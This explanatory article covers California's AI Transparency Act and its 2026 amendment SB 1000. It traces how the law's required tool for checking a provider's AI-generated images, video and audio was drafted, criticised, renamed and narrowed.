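# California SB 1000 and the tools AI providers must offer for checking AI-generated content

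## What are these tools, and how did California come to require them?

Generative AI is software that produces new pictures, video, sound or text resembling the material its developers trained it on. The California AI Transparency Act requires companies that build such systems to give the public a free tool for checking whether an image, video or audio recording came from the company's own system. When this requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act called the tool an "AI detection tool". Senate Bill 1000 (SB 1000), which amended the Act on 30 September 2026, replaced it with a "disclosure verification tool" and changed both what the tool must do and who must offer one.

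OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has run a public web page for checking content since May 2026. Suppose a voter receives a picture of a burning ballot drop box a few days before an election, doubts it, and uploads it to the page. The checker looks for a signed record attached to the file and an invisible pattern in the pixels, both of which OpenAI adds to images from ChatGPT. If it finds either one, the voter learns that an OpenAI tool likely processed the picture. OpenAI explains on its help page that these marks do not show whether ChatGPT drew the whole scene or only retouched a photograph, who made the request, or why.

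So the drop box may really have burned. Someone could have photographed it and then asked ChatGPT to brighten the picture, which could leave the same mark. Someone could also add the mark to a real picture on purpose. *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of SB 1000 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes how a user can feed a genuine image through a generator and get it back unaltered except for a watermark indicating AI origin.

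If the check finds nothing, the voter knows even less. The picture may come from another company's generator, whose marks OpenAI's page does not look for. It may still come from ChatGPT, because a screenshot or file conversion can strip the attached record, and heavy cropping or compression can ruin the pattern in the pixels. Or it may be an unedited, three-year-old photograph of a fire in another state, with a false caption. OpenAI said in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), which announced the page, that it would draw no definite conclusion when a check finds nothing.

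The voter probably wanted to know whether the picture was AI-made and whether the event happened. OpenAI's page only checks whether OpenAI's own system made or altered the file. This limit comes from the statute as much as from OpenAI, because the Act has only ever required each provider to offer a tool that recognises its own output. The voter could try every provider's tool, but finding nothing would still not prove the picture genuine, since any marks may have been lost before it reached the voter.

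### Four ways to recognise a file

*California AI Transparency Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the original bill, takes a list of four methods from a Brookings Institution guide.

A provider can attach *signed metadata* to a file. This metadata records which tool made the file and when, and its cryptographic signature lets software check who issued the record and whether anyone has tampered with it. The best-known format is Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft.

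A *watermark* is part of the content itself. The generator slightly changes the pixels or sound in ways that a person does not notice but a matching decoder can find. OpenAI uses SynthID, a watermark that Google DeepMind developed.

A provider can also keep a *stored record* of everything its system produces, and compare each uploaded file with that archive.

The remaining method is a *classifier*, a model that uses a file's statistical traits to estimate whether AI made it, and it works without a mark or an archive.

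Metadata, watermarks and stored records are available only if the provider added or saved them when its system created the file. They therefore suit a duty that covers a company's own output, but they don't work on a picture from a generator whose developer took no such step. A classifier could in principle examine a picture from any source, but its result is an estimate, and it can mistake a genuine photograph for an AI-generated image. OpenAI previewed an image classifier for researchers in 2024. The public page it opened two years later checks for metadata and a watermark.

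### The words the Act uses

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) calls these marks manifest and latent disclosures. It defines "manifest" as "easily perceived, understood, or recognized by a natural person", so a *manifest disclosure* is a label that people can see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" across the corner of an image. "Latent" means "present but not manifest", so a *latent disclosure* is information about origin that software can read but a viewer does not notice. Content Credentials and SynthID both fit that description. SB 1000 deleted the two definitions but still requires providers to include a "latent disclosure", presumably in the same sense.

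*Provenance data* is the information that such marks carry about where a file came from and how people or programs have changed it. The 2024 definition covered any data embedded in the content or its metadata to verify authenticity, origin or history of modification. The new definition covers such data only if its format complies with, or works with, "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body", according to the final text reproduced by CalMatters (2026), a news organisation that tracks California bills. The new definition may therefore exclude a mark of a company's own design that nobody else's software can read, which the old definition plainly covered.

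Both versions of the Act single out *system provenance data*, which is provenance data that nobody could reasonably tie to a particular user and that concerns either the type of device, system or service that produced the file or the file's authenticity. The tool must show this data to whoever runs a check, while details about people come under stricter rules.

The duty applies to a *covered provider*, meaning a person or company that "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system open to the public in California. The 2024 text covered only systems with more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users. SB 1000 removed that threshold, so a small developer with a public image generator now has the same basic duty as OpenAI or Google.

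The Act's duties to offer a tool and to embed a latent disclosure apply only to images, video, audio and combinations of them. They don't cover text, although the Act's definition of a generative AI system mentions it. The Act therefore doesn't help a teacher who suspects that a chatbot wrote an essay.

### From a promise to a statute

AI companies first publicly committed to supplying a checker for their own output on 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted voluntary commitments that the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). For audio and visual content, the seven companies agreed to develop watermarking or provenance systems and, in the wording that OpenAI reproduced in *Moving AI governance forward*, "tools or APIs" with which people could determine whether a company's own system had created a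 given item. (An API, or application programming interface, lets other software use a tool directly.) The mark had to identify the service or model, but not necessarily the user. The commitment did not cover content that people could easily tell from reality, or things like the default voices of AI assistants.

The White House commitments already contained much of what California later required. They covered only a company's own output, applied only to pictures and sound, and separated a file's origin from its user's identity. They lacked enforcement. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), an Associated Press report from the day of the announcement, noted that the commitments gave no detail on who would hold the companies accountable. A second round, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), repeated the pledge on audio and visual content.

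State Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park, turned the promise into a bill, SB 942, modelled largely on a federal proposal, the AI Labeling Act of 2023. His March 2024 draft went much further than the final law. It covered text, made visible labels compulsory, and required providers to register with the state's Department of Technology, which would publish a list of them with links to their tools.

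According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, a coalition of industry groups that included TechNet objected that no program could watermark text, so nobody could comply with that part of the bill. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, accepted other parts of the bill but objected to the detection tool. It argued that existing detectors were so poor that the state should not endorse them, citing one of the largest, which had judged sections of the United States Constitution highly likely to be AI-generated. This was a fair complaint about classifiers, especially text classifiers, but it is much weaker against a tool that looks for a mark its own provider embedded. Such a tool usually fails because the mark is missing. Becker answered that the known weaknesses were no reason to give up on transparency, and that imperfect watermarks would still give some protection.

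The Legislature kept the tool but dropped text and the registry from the bill. The visible label became an option that providers had to offer users. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 19 September 2024, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024), and it became chapter 291 of that year's statutes. Becker's office described the tool in *Governor Signs Landmark AI Transparency Bill, Empowering Consumers to Identify AI-Generated Content* as a way to assess where content came from when no label was readily available.

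The industry's point about text is now partly out of date. In October 2026 OpenAI began to watermark the text that ChatGPT writes for users in the European Union, because the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text. But the detector still misses many marked texts. OpenAI tested it in the EU's 24 official languages, with the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. At the watermark's ordinary strength, it caught 69.0% of marked texts in Spanish, its best language, and 42.2% in Romanian, its worst. OpenAI gives access to the text detector only to research, academic and similar institutions that apply for it. California's lawmakers left text out again in 2026. In its June analysis that year, the Assembly committee wrote that how to watermark text was "far less clear" than for images and video.

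SB 942 was to start on 1 January 2026, but on 13 October 2025 Newsom signed Assembly Bill 853 (AB 853), by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, which moved the start to 2 August 2026. The delay gave companies more time and matched the date on which the EU's own marking rules would begin, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026), first published by Local News Matters. The three academics who chaired the EU's working group on marking and detection credited the Californian law with helping them negotiate Europe's code of practice, in a statement from Becker's office titled *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), which gives the date a day early.

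AB 853 also added requirements beyond the tool. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must detect and display provenance data in what their users post, and sites that host AI models for download must not knowingly offer models that fail to place the required disclosures. From 2028, makers of cameras and recorders must build latent disclosures into new devices. The Assembly committee bluntly summarized the plan as labeling all AI-generated content "fake", labeling a good part of real content "real", and showing the labels prominently online.

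Under the additions, platforms have to read provenance data only if it complies with widely adopted specifications. Becker argued that the 2024 law held AI developers to no such standard, so they could embed marks that no platform would read or pass on to users. He overstated this somewhat, since SB 942 did require latent disclosures to be "consistent with widely accepted industry standards". But its definition of provenance data was not limited to data that met such standards, and the law did not require one company's marks to work with another's software.

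Becker introduced SB 1000 on 9 February 2026 (California Senate, *Senate Daily Summary*, 2026) to address this and other complaints. He wrote it as an urgency measure, which takes effect on signature. By June the Senate had passed it by 33 votes to 1, and the Assembly committee still expected it to amend the Act before the August start. The bill was not enacted in time, and the 2024 duty came into force as written on 2 August. At a press conference the next day, Becker explained the bill that would change it. Neither Meta nor Google responded that day to requests for comment on whether they were complying, according to Piedmont Exedra.

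Governor Newsom signed SB 1000 on 30 September 2026, one of a batch of AI bills announced in *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). It became chapter 861 and took effect immediately. The duty to offer an "AI detection tool" had been in force for about two months. The next day, in *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster warned clients that companies that had just prepared for the old rules would have to revisit many of their measures. SB 1000 also bars anyone from continuing a lawsuit filed before 30 September if the conduct at issue would not violate the amended Act.

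## What did the 2024 law ask an AI detection tool to do?

From 2 August to 30 September 2026, section 22757.2 of California's Business and Professions Code required each covered provider to offer users a free "AI detection tool." The section listed six criteria for the tool but did not define the term. The Legislature had settled the criteria by the end of August 2024.

The tool had to let a user "assess" whether the provider's own system had created or altered an image, a video, an audio recording or a combination of these. The law set no minimum for "altered", so if someone asked a chatbot to crop a holiday photograph, the tool had to cover the result. "Assess" is a fairly weak requirement, so an answer such as "likely" would presumably have been enough.

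The tool also had to output any system provenance data it detected in the file, such as the name of the generator, even if the data was not the provider's own. For example, if the tool found a camera maker's record in a photograph, it had to show that record. But the provider decided what the tool looked for, so a company could avoid most of this work by building a tool that read only the company's own marks.

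The law barred the tool from revealing personal provenance data, meaning provenance data that contained personal information, or unique details of a device, system or service that someone could reasonably tie to a particular user.

The tool had to be open to the public, although a provider could set reasonable limits on access to protect its generative system against demonstrable security risks. It had to let users upload content or provide a URL linking to it. It also had to support an API, so people could run checks without visiting the provider's website. For example, a newsroom could use an API to check every picture readers send in.

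Besides meeting these six criteria, the provider had to collect users' feedback on how well the tool worked and incorporate relevant feedback into "any attempt" to improve it. The law did not require the provider to attempt improvements. The California Legislature's draft of 20 March 2024 had provided only for complaints that the tool failed to detect the provider's content. The final wording also covered complaints about false positives, such as one from a photographer whose genuine picture the tool had attributed to AI.

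### The mark that the tool had to read

Section 22757.3 required providers to place a latent disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems created. The disclosure had to convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. It had to be consistent with widely accepted industry standards and extraordinarily difficult to remove. The provider's own AI detection tool had to be able to detect it.

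This last condition linked the two duties by requiring a provider to let others read the mark it embedded. A classifier alone could not meet the Act, because classifiers don't read marks. Beyond that, the provider could design the mark and the reader as a pair.

In a June 2024 analysis, the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that a small or low-resolution picture could hold every detail in one disclosure. The bill therefore let the provider embed a link to a permanent web page that held the details. Because a link is short, the generator could repeat it many times across a picture, and a copy might survive even if someone cropped or covered much of it.

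The two sections did not match exactly. The tool had to cover content that the system "created or altered", but the duty to embed a mark applied to AI-generated content "created by" the system. Suppose a user uploads a photograph and asks the system to remove a person from the background. Read literally, the Act may not have required a mark in the edited photograph, but the tool still had to help the public recognise it. The drafters may have been careless, since the mark had to identify the system that "created or altered the content".

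### What the text left out

The Act set no accuracy standard. It did not specify what share of a provider's output its tool had to recognise, or how high the tool's false positive rate (the share of other files that it wrongly attributes to the provider's system) could be. It also did not require providers to test their tools or publish the results. A provider could claim that its tool let a user "assess" where a picture came from whether the tool recognised nine in ten of the company's pictures or three in ten. The word implied some minimum, since a tool that answered at random surely would not qualify, but a prosecutor would have had no numerical threshold to cite.

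The Act also deliberately left the method open. The Assembly committee called the wording on disclosures "intentionally ambiguous" and noted that the bill carefully avoided the word "watermark". A rival bill that year, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's AB 3211, would have made watermarks compulsory. The committee described SB 942 as setting a minimum standard and leaving providers free to innovate beyond it. That made sense for technology that was changing quickly, but it made it harder to say what a good tool was.

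Third, section 22757.2 omitted any exception for what is technically impossible, so the duty to offer a working tool was unconditional on its face. Section 22757.3, by contrast, required the latent disclosure to convey its details only as far as was "technically feasible and reasonable", and to resist removal only as far as was technically feasible.

How much this mattered depends on what the tool had to do with a file that had lost its mark. Suppose someone takes a screenshot of a picture made by the provider's AI system, and the mark does not survive. The provider could argue that the loss was excused because no feasible mark would have survived. That argument would not excuse the tool, which still had to let a user assess whether the system had created the picture.

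A provider's best answer would have been that a tool gives the user something to assess if it looks for the mark and accurately reports when it finds none. An analysis in CalMatters' *SB 942* (2024), a collection of the bill's versions and analyses, supports this answer. The Assembly Judiciary Committee prepared the analysis for its hearing on 2 July 2024 and imagined a tool that reads marks. In its example, a person uploads a fake video of President Biden and learns from the embedded disclosures which company's system made it and when.

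The Act's structure, however, suggests that the tool had to do more than read marks. One criterion required it to let a user assess a file's origin, and a separate one required it to output the provenance data it found. If reading marks were enough, the first criterion would have added little to the second. The argument that reading marks was enough still seems stronger, because the Act did so much to ensure that there would be a mark to read, but a provider that relied on that argument was taking some risk.

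### An upload, a URL or both?

The Act required that the tool "allows a user to upload content or provide a uniform resource locator". It is unclear whether the provider or the user could choose between the two.

Suppose a city requires every café to let customers pay by cash or card. Most people would take this to mean that the customer chooses, but the owner of a cash-only café could argue that accepting one of the two is enough. Similarly, a provider whose tool accepted only uploads could argue that it had met the criterion.

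The bill's history does not settle whether a tool must accept both uploads and URLs. The March draft already said "upload content or a URL", and no later draft replaced "or" with "both". The California Senate Judiciary Committee mentioned only uploading when it explained the tool in April 2024, as did the Assembly Judiciary Committee in its Biden example. This suggests that legislators thought of uploading as the main route, but summaries leave things out, and neither committee addressed the question.

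The wording slightly supports reading the choice as the user's, because the clause describes what the tool "allows a user to" do. Where the drafters clearly meant to give the provider a choice, they wrote "either", as in the provision that the latent disclosure could convey its details "either directly or through a link".

The practical consequences also support letting the user choose between the two methods. If the provider could choose, a tool that accepted only URLs would comply, but it would be useless for checking a picture received in a private message, which has no public address. An upload-only tool does less harm, because users can usually save a picture and then upload it, though this is a nuisance on a phone. A cautious provider would have offered both methods, but one that offered only uploads would have had a reasonable defence.

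### How the duty narrowed during 2024

When Becker introduced SB 942 on 17 January 2024, the bill said only that the Legislature intended to create a mechanism for consumers to determine easily whether any generative AI had made an image, recording, video or text. The draft of 20 March limited the tool to detecting the provider's own output, and later amendments removed much of the remaining requirement.

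| Draft (2024) | What the tool had to cover | Detail about AI-made parts | Where the public would find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Text, images, video, audio, multimedia | The "extent" of AI creation | Provider's website and app, and a state registry |
| 16 May | Unchanged | Unchanged | Provider's website and app |
| 20 June and 3 July | Images, video, audio, "other digital content" | Which parts the system created or altered | Provider's website and app |
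| 19 August | Images, video, audio and combinations | None | Anywhere open to the public |
| 23 August (final) | Unchanged | None | Anywhere open to the public, with limits for security |

The California Legislature first cut the registry, in its draft of 16 May, along with the fee the state could have charged providers to cover the registry's cost. Without a registry, people had to find out for themselves which companies offered a tool and where.

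Legislators took longer to remove text from the content the tool had to cover. In June the Assembly committee deleted the word "text" from the list but left the phrase "other digital content", which the committee warned in its own analysis people could read to include text. The amendments of 19 August removed this ambiguity by replacing the phrase with "content that is any combination thereof".

The duty to show which parts of a file were AI-made stayed in the bill for about two months. It grew out of the March draft, which let a person ask to what "extent" the provider's system had created something. The June amendments made this more exact, and the California Legislature's draft of 3 July kept the change. The tool had to let a user determine which parts the system had created or altered, and the latent disclosure had to record those parts. The California Legislature's draft of 19 August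 deleted both requirements.

This was probably the most useful thing the public lost. The voter with the picture of a burning ballot drop box could have learned whether the system had drawn the flames or only brightened the sky. It was also probably the hardest requirement to meet. A map of edited regions takes up much more room than the provider's name and a date, and the committee had already doubted that small files could hold all the details.

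Two changes on 23 August further reduced the duty. The Legislature allowed providers to limit access to the tool for security reasons. It also deleted "create and" from "create and make available", so a provider had to make a tool available "but not necessarily create" it, according to an Assembly floor analysis. A provider could therefore offer someone else's tool, as long as that tool could recognise the provider's own output.

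### The objections and the replies

The main opposition came from a coalition of TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and NetChoice. TechNet's *SB 942 (Becker)* (2024), the coalition's letter of 11 June, argued that watermarks were still very unreliable. It reported that researchers at the University of Maryland had broken every watermarking method then available and had inserted fake watermarks and credentials into images. It also said that cropping, resizing or taking a screenshot could defeat some watermarks. The coalition wanted California to wait for the federal standards being developed under President Biden's executive order on AI, and to rely on simple disclosure in the meantime.

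Parts of the letter did not apply to the bill. It listed the registry as a requirement almost four weeks after the Legislature had removed it. It also objected that companies could not reliably detect content from other companies' generators, though the bill did not require them to. The letter conceded that a provider could control whether its own content was marked. Its point about broken and forged marks did apply, because the tool would depend on the provider's marks.

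Becker replies that imperfect watermarks still give some protection. This is a good answer to the problem of removal, because many people who pass on a picture never try to strip its mark, and a tool that catches only their copies is better than none. But it does not answer the problem of forgery, because a tool that detects a forged mark on a genuine photograph gives false support to the claim that the photograph is AI-made.

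Becker also wrote that the bill recognised the need to keep adapting the safeguards. At the time, it required the Department of Technology to review the disclosure rules at least every two years and recommend changes. The June amendments deleted that review, leaving only the feedback duty and the reference to industry standards to keep the law up to date.

By August the coalition was asking for a technical feasibility standard. The Legislature added one for the contents of the latent disclosure on 19 August and widened it to "feasible and reasonable" four days later, but never extended it to the detection tool. A Senate floor analysis listed no opposition as of 28 August. The coalition may have been satisfied, or may not have written again about the final version.

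Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, objected to the state endorsing flawed detectors and added that these would often flag the writing of people who are not native English speakers. The Assembly committee agreed that detection tools often fail, and called the bill's approach "fraught". But it pointed out that the group's examples were mostly about text, and that a provider might succeed where general tools fail because it knows exactly how it marked its own output. By July Oakland Privacy was among the bill's registered supporters. The state no longer planned to publish a list of tools, which had been much of the reason the requirement looked like an endorsement.

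The committee also suggested that a company whose system runs entirely online could rely on stored records, perhaps cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, but nobody can feasibly rebuild the file from it. The committee thought checking an upload against these records would be quick and easy. That is true for an exact copy, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different code, so the altered image would not match the record.

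Alan Kyle, a technology policy specialist, still criticised the bill in Techdirt's *California AI Bill Tells GenAI Startups To Nerd Harder*. He accepted that the amendments had fixed two serious faults, the compulsory labels and the inclusion of text, but objected that lawmakers were still mandating tools without regard for how inaccurate they might be. He also complained that startups would have only four months to build a tool. The August amendments addressed this by moving the start date to January 2026.

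Kyle's other criticisms were harder to answer. The Assembly Judiciary Committee had justified the bill with cases that the tool could hardly have helped with. One was a robocall in a clone of Biden's voice, which a voter would have had to record before checking. Another was a faked video conference that cost a company $25 million, and the employee had no way to upload anything during the call. A third was students making fake nude pictures of classmates, and proving a picture is fake does not undo the harm.

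Kyle wrote that even for an ordinary picture from social media, a user would have to try one provider's tool after another until one recognised it, without knowing how many tools there were. The registry would at least have listed the tools. The API requirement let someone build a single page that queried every provider's tool at once, but the Act did not require anyone to build it.

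## What did SB 1000 change about the tool?

Under SB 1000, a provider must still offer a free public tool that lets users assess whether the provider's system created or altered a file. The bill renamed the tool, excluded small edits, and limited the data the tool must show to data that follows industry standards. It also rewrote the neighbouring section on latent disclosures, which largely determines what the tool will find in a file.

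The table compares the California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2024) with the final text of SB 1000, as reproduced by CalMatters. Legislators amended the bill three times, and the fullest committee analyses, from April and June 2026, describe earlier versions.

| Point | 2024 wording | Final SB 1000 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "AI detection tool" | "disclosure verification tool" |
| What a user can assess | Whether the system "created or altered" the content | The same, "except by minor modification" |
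| Provenance data | Any data placed in a file or its metadata to verify its origin, history or authenticity | Information on origin and history, in a standards-based format |
| Files that need a latent disclosure | Those "created by" the system | Those "created or altered, except by minor modification" |
| Link between disclosure and tool | "detectable by" | "compatible with" |
| Another company's tool | Not mentioned | Allowed on three conditions |
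| Use without visiting the website | An API | "technology, including" an API |
| Visible label | Provider must offer it as an option | No requirement |
| "Technically feasible", latent disclosure | Limits two of the four criteria | Limits the whole duty |
| "Technically feasible", tool | Absent | Absent |

SB 1000 also revised the rules on personal information and on limiting access to the tool. It did not change the requirement that a user can "upload content or provide" a URL, so it remains unclear whether a provider may accept only uploads or only URLs. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), had told clients in August that a tool must accept both.

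### A new name for the same question

The old name, "AI detection tool," sounds like software that examines a picture to work out whether AI made it, while the new name, "disclosure verification tool," sounds like software that looks for a declaration in the file and checks it. The new name fits the checker OpenAI already offered.

The sentence describing the tool's main task changed much less. It still concerns whether the provider's system "created or altered" the content and does not mention a disclosure. The Act does not define the tool's old name or its new one.

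The committees gave no specific reason for the new name. In June, the California Assembly's privacy committee listed the change among "various minor adjustments". The drafters also used the name inconsistently. The 26 March version renamed the tool but still required a provider's marks to be detectable by its "AI detection tool", and the final text twice uses the hybrid "AI disclosure verification tool".

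The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supported the bill, considered the change more important. It wrote that the new term shifted the obligation "from passive detection to active and embedded disclosure". This overstates what SB 1000 changed, because the 2024 law already required providers to embed disclosures that their tools could detect. The new term could still influence how a court reads the duty to let users assess a file's origin, especially when the file has lost its embedded disclosure.

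### Edits that no longer count

Under the 2024 law, a provider's tool had to cover a holiday photograph that its chatbot had merely cropped. SB 1000 excludes content that the system changed only by a "minor modification", which means any of eight edits:

- a change to brightness, contrast or colour
- sharpening
- saturating
- file resizing
- scaling
- cropping
- file format conversions
- denoising and removal of background noise in audio

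The California Senate's privacy committee explained in April that the change would keep "more minor AI alterations" from triggering the bill's requirements. This is reasonable, because if someone asks a chatbot to brighten a real wedding photograph, a tool that attributes the photograph to AI could mislead people into thinking the wedding was faked, even though the tool's result is accurate.

The exclusion applies only to edits that the provider's own system makes. If the system generates a picture from scratch and someone later crops it in another program, the tool must still cover the picture because the system created it. Providers might have preferred a wider exclusion, since cropping and file conversion can destroy the marks their tools detect.

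The Act also does not forbid providers from marking files after minor edits. A company may find it simpler to mark everything its system returns, and its tool must then output any system provenance data it detects. A voter who checks a photograph of a burning ballot drop box could therefore still get a positive result because someone had asked ChatGPT to brighten it.

The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), an advocacy group, broadly agreed with the exclusion but said the list was ambiguous. In April it asked for more specific descriptions of the editing techniques. On 9 June the Legislature changed "resizing" to "file resizing" and "format conversions" to "file format conversions", and deleted "resampling", which means recalculating a file's pixels or sound samples at a different density. Adding "file" helped a little, because without it a provider could have argued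 that enlarging one person in a group photograph was "resizing".

Most of the ambiguity remains, because the list names kinds of edit but doesn't limit their size or effect. "A change to brightness, contrast, or color" plainly covers making a grey sky slightly bluer. Read literally, it also covers turning a traffic light from green to red in a photograph of a car crash. Cropping can remove the person a politician was shaking hands with. "Scaling" could include using AI to enlarge a small, blurred picture, which may add a face or number plate that the original didn't show.

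The last item is ambiguous. If "in audio" applies to both "denoising" and the removal of background noise, the exclusion covers only sound. If it applies only to the removal of background noise, the exclusion also covers denoising images, and an AI system could clean up a dark, grainy photograph, adding plausible detail, without triggering the Act.

A minor modification means "any of the following alterations", whatever their effect. It would therefore be difficult for a court to hold that a listed edit stops being "minor" when it changes what a picture appears to prove.

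SB 1000 made the Act stricter for larger edits. The 2024 law may not have required a provider to embed a mark in a photograph that its system had only altered. Providers must now embed a mark in content that their systems create or alter, except for minor modifications. The duty to offer a tool covers the same content, with the same exception.

The latent disclosure must also convey "whether the GenAI system created or altered the content". The better reading is that it must state which of the two happened. If a provider could write "created or altered" in every file, the requirement would be pointless, since that is true of every file that needs a mark.

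If the disclosure states this in a standards-based format, the tool will presumably have to show it, because the information concerns the file's authenticity and does not identify a user. The voter could then learn that the system had altered an existing picture of the drop box, though not whether it had added the flames. This restores a small part of what the public lost in August 2024, when the Legislature dropped the requirement to show which parts of a file were made by AI.

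### Marks that platforms will read

The new definition of provenance data is meant to match AB 853, the 2025 law that gave large online platforms duties of their own. These include social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services, and stand-alone search engines, with more than 2 million unique monthly users during the preceding 12 months.

Under AB 853's wording, from 1 January 2027 a large platform must check whether content on its service carries provenance data that complies with "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body". It must tell users when system provenance data reliably indicates that AI generated or substantially altered the content, or that a camera or recorder captured it. The notice must include the name of the AI system or device, where applicable, and whether any digital signatures are available. The platform must also let users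 inspect the data, and must not knowingly strip it if keeping it is technically feasible.

This left a gap. Suppose a provider puts a watermark of its own design in every picture, and its tool reads that watermark perfectly. A user then posts one of the pictures on a large social network. AB 853 does not require the network to look for that watermark, so other users may see no notice. To find out where the picture came from, they would have to guess which company made it and upload a copy to that company's tool.

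Senator Becker warned that such marks could produce a "fragmented ecosystem". The Senate committee wrote that the new definition was meant to align the whole Act and ensure that large platforms were "deciphering such information". SB 1000 therefore ties provenance data to the kind of specifications that AB 853 describes. It separately requires each latent disclosure to be "compliant or interoperable with widely recognized industry standards", which is firmer than the 2024 law's "consistent with".

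The new definition also slightly reduces what a tool must show. System provenance data is a kind of provenance data, so a tool that finds another company's private, non-standard mark no longer has to report it. The public loses little, because few tools could have read such a mark.

A small gap may remain between the two laws. AB 853 requires platforms to detect data that is "compliant with" the specifications, while SB 1000 also lets providers use data that is "interoperable with" them. A provider could meet its duty with a format that platforms have no clear duty to read. If "interoperable" means that software built for the standard can read the data, platforms will probably detect it anyway. If it means only that someone could build a converter, the original problem could return.

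Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's AB 2713, still pending when Morgan Lewis wrote on 3 August, proposed further changes to the platform rules. The version in the California Assembly's (2026) analysis would let platforms offer provenance data as a separate download, in a format that people could not easily attach to unrelated content. It would also bar platforms from knowingly stripping the data from downloaded files. According to CalMatters, the bill would have platforms tell users whether provenance data was embedded in the content, attached to it "or otherwise associated with" it. The last phrase could cover a record kept on a server.

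The Legislature declared in SB 1000 that provenance law needed to be "adaptive and technologically agnostic", but the new definition favours methods that already have a standard. Someone who invents a tougher watermark must now get a standards body to adopt it or make it work with an existing format. This requirement seems reasonable because it leads to marks that platforms will read, though it could slow improvement in a technology that the Legislature itself called "still developing".

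### From "detectable by" to "compatible with"

The 2024 law required a provider's mark to be "detectable by" the provider's own tool, and SB 1000 changed this to "compatible with" the tool. The Legislature reached the new wording in three steps.

Becker's original bill required marks to be detectable only if they did not follow widely accepted standards. A provider using a standard format could have relied on other parties' detection tools, and its own tool might not have had to read its marks. The amendments of 26 March restored the requirement for all marks. On 9 June the Legislature replaced "detectable by" with "compatible with".

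The committees did not explain the last change. The same amendments allowed providers to use another company's tool if it was "compatible with" their disclosures, and the drafters may have wanted to use the same word for both situations.

"Compatible" can be a weaker requirement than "detectable." A provider could argue that its mark and tool are compatible because they use the same format, even if the tool misses the mark in most compressed copies. Under the old wording, a prosecutor could have replied that a mark the tool usually misses is not detectable.

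The change in wording probably matters less than it seems. A tool that could not find the provider's marks in undamaged files would hardly be compatible with them. The old law did not set a detection rate for damaged files either, so a prosecutor would have had to argue about what "detectable" implied. Still, courts often assume that legislators who change a word intend to change the law's meaning, and the new word is easier for providers to satisfy.

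### Using another company's tool

A provider may now meet its whole tool duty by directing users to a third party's disclosure verification tool. The third party's tool must be:

1. in compliance with section 22757.2, which contains the criteria for all tools;
2. compatible with the latent disclosures in content that the provider's system produces or alters; and
3. clearly and conspicuously accessible through the user interface of the provider's AI system.

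The 2024 law already let providers offer a tool they hadn't created, but it was unclear whether a link to someone else's website was enough. SB 1000 expressly permits such a link, which matters more now that it has also brought small developers under the Act. For example, a two-person company with a public image generator can adopt a standard format and send users to an established tool that reads it.

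The provider can rely on this option only if the other company's tool complies. The tool stops meeting the criteria if its owner starts charging for it or removes the technology that lets people use it without visiting a website. The small provider could then be in breach because of the owner's decision, which it may not have noticed.

The third condition, that the provider put a link to the tool where users of its system will readily see it, applies only when the provider uses someone else's tool. A provider that builds its own must make it publicly accessible, but section 22757.2 does not require a link inside the image generator. The link helps the person who makes a picture more than the person who later receives it and doubts it, since the recipient may never open the generator. The condition could also be awkward for a developer that releases only a downloadable model, which may have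 no user interface.

SB 1000 also loosened the rule on how people can use a tool without visiting the provider's website. The tool previously had to support an API, but now it must support "technology, including an application programming interface", that serves the same purpose.

"Including" may introduce an example, in which case a browser extension or a downloadable program would be enough, or it may mean that the tool must support an API and perhaps other technology as well. Elsewhere the Act uses "including, but not limited to" for examples, as in its definition of a capture device, which slightly supports the stricter reading. But the Legislature had little reason to change the sentence if it wanted to keep the API compulsory. Morrison Foerster listed the requirement among those that had not changed, yet described it simply as supporting technology that works without a visit to the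 website.

The difference matters most to organisations that check many files, such as a newsroom that receives thousands of pictures and needs an API to check them. A reader who wants to check one picture can use a browser extension.

### The end of the optional visible label

The 2024 law required providers to let users add a visible label (a "manifest disclosure"). SB 1000 removed this requirement, though providers may still offer labels.

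Becker and the Senate committee gave three related reasons:

- Visible labels are easy to fake. Anyone can type "AI-generated" on a genuine photograph.
- Labels on some pictures encourage people to trust the rest. Becker wrote that labels create "a binary signal", which makes labelled content look suspect and unlabelled content look authentic, whether or not either impression is right.
- A label can contradict the data inside the file. The Legislature declared that "conflicting manifest and latent provenance information" damages trust in both the content and the people shown in it.

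As an example of faked labels, ForensicVB, a company that supported the bill, cited reports that offenders on the dark web were labelling real child abuse images "AI-generated" in the hope that investigators would turn to other cases first.

This is a strong reason for investigators not to trust visible labels, but a weaker reason to abolish the option, because the offenders can add the words with any image editor and SB 1000 does not stop them. The bill's supporters could reply that official labels from well-known companies would teach people, including investigators, to believe such labels in general. That is plausible, but the company offered no evidence for it beyond the reports.

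Invisible marks have some of the same problems. The Assembly committee pointed out that people can forge watermarks too. A tool that reports some pictures as AI-made may also lead people to trust the others too much. Signed metadata has a clear advantage over a typed label because software can check who signed it.

TechNet, an industry group, praised the bill for dropping "unfeasible manifest labeling requirements". "Unfeasible" is an odd description of the 2024 rule, because printing a label on a picture is easy and the law required the label to be hard to remove only to the extent technically feasible.

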